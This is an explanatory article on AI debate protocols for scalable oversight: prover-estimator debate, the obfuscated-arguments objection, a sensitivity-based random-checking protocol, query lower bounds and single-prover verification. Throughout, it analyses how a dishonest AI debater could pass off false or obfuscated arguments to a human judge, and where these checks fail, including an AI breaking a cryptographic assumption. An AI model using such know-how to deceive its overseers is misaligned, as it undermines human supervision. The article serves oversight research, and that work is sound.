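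Together these imply that Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly in every Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then gives his best reply. For ε = 0.01, she answers more than 95% correctly. Each player may fall only slightly short of their best strategy.

The conditions are strict. Alice may be unable to answer the subclaims on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions, and the decomposition may be unstable on at most the same fraction. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 3 and five splits, that is about 14 questions in a million. The guarantee is also an average over a distribution of questions, so it doesn't show that the winner of any particular debate was right.

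Bob has to be able to do what Alice can do. In the proof, he can run Alice's strategy as often as he likes, within his size limit. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may make arguments he can't rebut.

### Bob exists, but nobody knows how to build him

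To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix Alice's strategy and construct Bob's estimates against it. They start by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. Then they look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish these estimates from the truth on average. If they find one, they shift the estimates slightly to make the test work less well, then search again. This is online gradient descent, a standard optimization method, and its known convergence rate limits the number of shifts. Once no test works, Alice cannot reliably tell which way Bob is wrong. The finished Bob is a circuit that repeats all the shifts, consulting Alice's strategy as it does so.

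Choosing each shift requires comparing the estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". The algorithm shows that a small enough Bob exists, but it does not show that training would find him.

Even the Bob that exists may be very large. His size is at most a constant times *q* × 8^*q* × *n* × *d*²/η², where *n* is the length of the question and η is the error allowed when the last stake is scaled to 1. The equilibrium result sets η to ε/ρ^(*d*+1), so the bound grows as ρ^(2*d*+2). Each additional split multiplies the bound by ρ² and the number of pieces at the bottom by *q*. As arguments get deeper, the bound can stay smaller than the size of a search through all the pieces only if ρ² is less than *q*.

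With nine subclaims, ρ = 3, five splits and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ times *n*, while the whole argument has only 59,049 pieces. The bound therefore gives Alice no advantage over writing out the whole argument. If all nine subclaims were true in every majority vote, so that ρ = 1.8, the bound would drop below the number of pieces only after 38 splits, even leaving out *n*, and the full argument would then have about 10³⁶ pieces.

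These figures come from putting numbers into Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula with the unknown constant set to 1, and they do not appear in the paper. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a far smaller Bob may be enough. The researchers stress that prover-estimator debate has an advantage in training. If Bob picks subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, he catches a single flaw about once in *q*^*d* debates, or 59,049 here. They estimate that prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρ^*d*, which is 243 here.

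### A correction to the theorem

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Bob gave each subclaim a probability that depended on whether the earlier subclaims were true, and the definition of stability used these conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected protocol and proof. UK AISI's list of open problems dates from 2025, so its questions about "(ε, ρ)-stability" and "*s*-supportedness" use the old definitions.

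### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where they wrote that it needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice's argument is unstable, she may not be rewarded for a true answer, but she still can't expect to gain from a false one.

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment, but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and said the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always seen completeness as the hard part, meaning the ability to tell an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. A judge can already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with her comment.

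The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe the result. Prover-estimator debate rejects obfuscated arguments without Bob having to find the flaw, but it also rejects honest arguments that depend on every step. Its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, though perhaps rare in practice. One is a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, and so may have no compact argument to give a person. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

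She would prefer a protocol that would show whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. In the primality example they could, because they understand the mathematics behind the test well enough to judge a proposed lemma quickly. Such a protocol would let the judge trust some arguments that are both long and fragile.

### When no debater knows the answer

The theorems assume that some strategy available to Alice gets every subclaim right. They therefore don't cover questions that no model can answer yet, where an honest debater can only give its best guess.

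Suppose Alice can be right at most 70% of the time. With ε = 0.01, soundness limits her to 0.71 points on average against a good enough Bob, while an Alice who knew the answers and had stable arguments would earn close to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can use Alice's score to check whether training has worked. But a low score could also mean that Alice knows the answers and has only unstable arguments for them. A high score is reassuring only if Bob is playing well, since a poorly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice score highly too.

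A low score also doesn't show whether Alice was honest. If she thinks a drug has a 70% chance of working, her best guess is that it works, but no theorem guarantees that saying so will earn her more than saying the opposite. She can't state the 70% either, because the protocol accepts only yes or no as her opening answer. Developers who needed her best guess would have to get it another way.

### Trying it with language models

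The July 2026 version reports no experiments and still lists training language models this way as an open question. It does recommend that developers give the two models different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other estimates how plausible each part is. Developers can get the estimates by sampling a model several times or from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The paper also recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, because the theorem has Bob reply to a fixed Alice.

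Irving thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes would like experiments in which well-trained judges reach the right answer very reliably, instead of large studies that look for a small improvement over a baseline. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence that one proof is more natural would look like.

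## Can another protocol do better, and where is the limit?

Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and it relies on a Bob that nobody knows how to build. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice states an answer for every part of her argument, and Bob checks parts at random.

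Suppose an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and Alice defends the paper's claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees in advance to accept the claim if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do, and she has to name them.

If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 entries are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, about 1 in 4, of finding a false one. If Alice lists only 50 supporting papers, a single false entry is enough to make the claim false, and Bob's chance drops to 1 in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her conclusion is too sensitive to single errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. She can avoid the objection by listing 66 papers when only 49 support the claim, but then 17 of her entries are false.

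In general, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits it into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true. Under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, her answers must add up to the answer she has already given. Otherwise she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result is above a preset limit ρ, she loses.
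4. If not, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. Alice splits that subclaim in turn.
5. After *d* splits, a person answers the question that remains. Alice wins if the person's answer matches hers.

### Measuring how fragile a conclusion is

Bob's measure is fractional block sensitivity. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. When she lists 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*). The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program:

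- maximize the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks,
- with every *w*(*B*) at least 0,
- and, for each answer, with the weights of the blocks that contain it adding up to at most 1.

Every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the answers instead of the blocks. The problem is to find the smallest total weight such that the weights inside each sensitive block add up to at least 1. With 66 supporting papers, the best weights are 1/17 for each of them and 0 for the other 33, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each of them needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight.

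The weights can differ. Suppose a drug is acceptable if it passed a safety review and most of nine trials found a benefit, and Alice says that it passed and that six trials found a benefit. Reversing the review or any two of those six trials overturns her conclusion. The best weights are 1 for the review and 1/2 for each of the six trials, for a total of 4. Bob therefore picks the review with probability 1/4 and each of those trials with probability 1/8. If the conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false answer, whether Alice lied about the review or about the trials.

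The linear program's optimal value is the same number as the ρ in ρ-stability. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, dividing the probability of each possible set of errors by ε gives weights that satisfy the program's constraints. The conclusion is therefore wrong with probability at most ε times the optimal value. Stability depends on the true answers, but Bob can only calculate with the answers Alice gives, which are the true ones if she is honest.

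The calculation is easy for a majority vote because all the supporting papers are interchangeable. An arbitrary rule for combining *q* answers can have nearly 2^*q* sensitive blocks, so *q* has to be small unless the rule allows a similar shortcut.

### Why Bob catches a liar

Suppose Alice's answer to the main question is wrong. The agreed rule would give the right conclusion if all her answers to the subclaims were right, so some of them are false, and correcting exactly those would reverse the conclusion. Her false answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all her answers add up to at most ρ, or she would already have lost. Bob thus picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

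Alice then has to defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After *d* splits, the chance that she has lost, or will lose when the person answers, is at least ρ^(−*d*).

With three splits and 66 of 99 supporting papers at each split, Bob catches a lie about once in 4³ = 64 runs. With 50 of 99, he might catch it only once in 50³ = 125,000 runs. The whole argument has 99³ = 970,299 pieces at the lowest level. If Bob catches a lie once in 64 runs, repeating the debate 293 times gives him a 99% chance of catching it at least once, and a person answers at most one question per run. An honest Alice never loses a run if she can answer every subclaim and keep her argument within the limit, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

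That last step needs a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question, as the theorem assumes. If people's answers vary enough that an honest Alice loses 1.6% of her runs, her record looks the same as that of a liar whom Bob catches in one run out of 64. Longer arguments require even more consistent answers, because with five splits a liar might lose only one run in 1,024.

### What the new protocol improves

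The October protocol gives worst-case guarantees for stable arguments, so the guarantee now covers each individual question. Three months earlier, in July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary for this class, and that proving this was an open question.

Bob's job is also much easier. In prover-estimator debate, the proof constructs his estimates against one particular Alice, and the bound on his size can be extremely large. In this protocol, he uses the same strategy against every Alice. He only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, without knowing which of her answers are false or even being able to check them.

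Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both players, meaning that it is best whatever the other player does. For Bob, this is true only approximately and only over many runs. In a single run, he would do better to go straight to the lie if he happened to know where it was, but with enough runs, picking at random wins almost every time anyway.

They expect training to reach a dominant strategy more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob has to keep adapting to Alice. That seems plausible, but they report no experiments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives reasons for caution. It constructs problems that two opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any constant *c* above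 1, some problems can be learned with *c* mistakes if every verdict is right, but *k* wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *c* × *k*.

### How many questions any protocol must ask

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can work with many fewer questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, both can see the complete tree of subclaims, and they can question Alice as much as they like. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions to the human-judgment oracle *H*. For ρ = 4, three splits and a 1% error rate, that is 63 questions, compared with the protocol's 293 runs.

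The proof compares two possible versions of *H*. Sensitivities multiply from one split to the next, so the whole tree has sensitivity at least ρ^*d*. If Bob and the judge ask *m* questions, there is a set of bottom-level answers such that flipping them all would reverse the main conclusion, but the chance that any of the questions falls in the set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. The second version of *H* flips exactly these answers. This reverses the correct verdict, but Bob and the judge can notice the change only if they ask about an answer in the set.

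The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to ask only one question here, but Bob has to work through all 970,299 pieces to find the right one to ask about. So the bound doesn't measure how many hours people must spend. If Bob can predict human answers accurately, the process takes mostly computing time.

The proof also assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different, since if they were all the same, one answer would settle the debate. And it takes a single tree as given. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that the bound applies to the best decomposition of a claim, but the theorem does not rule out reaching the answer another way. In the primality example from the previous section, Alice's tree of intervals is as sensitive as a tree can be, yet the Miller-Rabin test settles the question without checking any of the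 intervals. The test can do this because it uses the mathematics of prime numbers, whereas the bound treats each answer as coming from a black box.

A mathematical proof needs every subclaim to be correct, so ρ = *q*, which is beyond the limit. Catching a single error by picking subclaims at random takes on the order of *q*^*d* runs, no better than checking everything. The black-box bound doesn't apply to a proof checker, which is another reason to write the mathematical parts in Lean, as the July paper suggests. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

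The query bound needs no unproven assumption about which problems are hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ask for fine-grained bounds on how much computing Bob needs, but these can no longer rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the 3SUM hypothesis, because both were refuted in October 2026. An OpenAI model refuted the first with a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3SAT, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcasts about the Topic*. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the second, which concerns finding three numbers that add up to zero.

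Li and colleagues see two possible ways past the limit. Bob might be able to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power too, which the current protocol ignores. Or researchers could assume something about human judgment instead of treating it as a complete black box.

### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), which the Alignment Project supported, Chen, Kalai and Xi would prefer a protocol without Bob. They object that debate needs two models with the same abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and they doubt that developers can count on this.

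The objection has less force against the October protocol, where Bob can be much weaker than Alice. His instructions are so mechanical that a trusted program could carry them out whenever it can solve the linear program. The protocol would then itself be a single-prover proof.

When a computation consults a black box, a single prover cannot always save the verifier much work. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this for a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random but fixed. For some computations of *t* steps, the verifier must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*, which is about as many as it would need to run the computation alone. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the protocol only has to stop cheaters with limited computing power. Unlike the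 older oracle results on interactive proofs, this one covers computations that the prover can easily run. The difficulty is again that one changed answer can reverse the output, and a verifier who checks a few answers at random will probably miss it.

Chen and colleagues found two cases that escape this result. In one of them the computation is ε-robust, which means that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The simplest version of their protocol works like this:

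1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that she can't change it later.
2. She proves that a record with this fingerprint leads to the output she claims, taking the recorded answers as given. This step never consults the oracle, so standard cryptographic proofs work.
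3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has her reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

With ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the computation used ten thousand or ten billion. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks pass is at most about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers it further. If 1% or fewer are false, the output is still correct because the computation is robust.

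In the other case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to ask it only one question. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier compares them at one random point, where a false polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value. But this point usually doesn't correspond to any real question, so a person couldn't supply the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, since any database can be extended to such a polynomial. However, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy would have to compute it from the whole database.

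Some of these guarantees hold even against cheaters with unlimited computing power, while others hold only against cheaters who run in polynomial time and assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | about 1/ε | any cheater |
| Robust, questions in *k* stages that depend on earlier answers | about *k*/ε | any cheater |
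| Robust, either kind | about 1/ε | polynomial-time cheaters |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | polynomial-time cheaters |

Protection against any cheater requires more resources. The verifier's computing work grows with the number of oracle questions in the whole computation, and the number of rounds grows with the computation's depth. The robust protocol that needs fewer resources assumes that nobody can find two records with the same fingerprint. This assumption is standard today, but a developer who relies on it to supervise a very capable AI is assuming that the AI won't find a way to break it.

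Robustness limits sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most a constant times 1/ε. Chen and colleagues sample all answers equally, whereas the October protocol can sample the ones that matter more often. In the three-level example with 66 supporting papers at each split, a liar needs at least 17³ = 4,913 false entries among the 970,299. Equal sampling finds one about once in 198 tries, and Bob's weighted sampling finds one about once in 59, because he never asks about papers that Alice doesn't rely on.

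The prover's workload differs more. Chen and colleagues' prover has to carry out and record the whole computation, including all 970,299 pieces. Alice has to answer only 99 subclaims at each of three splits, or 297 per run, and she can decide how to split each claim as she goes. But she has to know the answers to large subclaims without working through everything below them.

Neither approach helps with the legal contract that Chen and colleagues use as their motivating example, if one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority can make many tasks robust. But suppose 99 people judge each passage of a 1,000-passage contract and always agree with each other. A cheater still has to change only 50 of the 99,000 answers to get one bad passage approved. With ε at about 0.05%, the verifier would have to ask nearly 4,000 questions,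 while asking one person about every passage would take only 1,000.

Chen and colleagues' verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if the computation is far too long to run. They leave open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to do and therefore can't describe.
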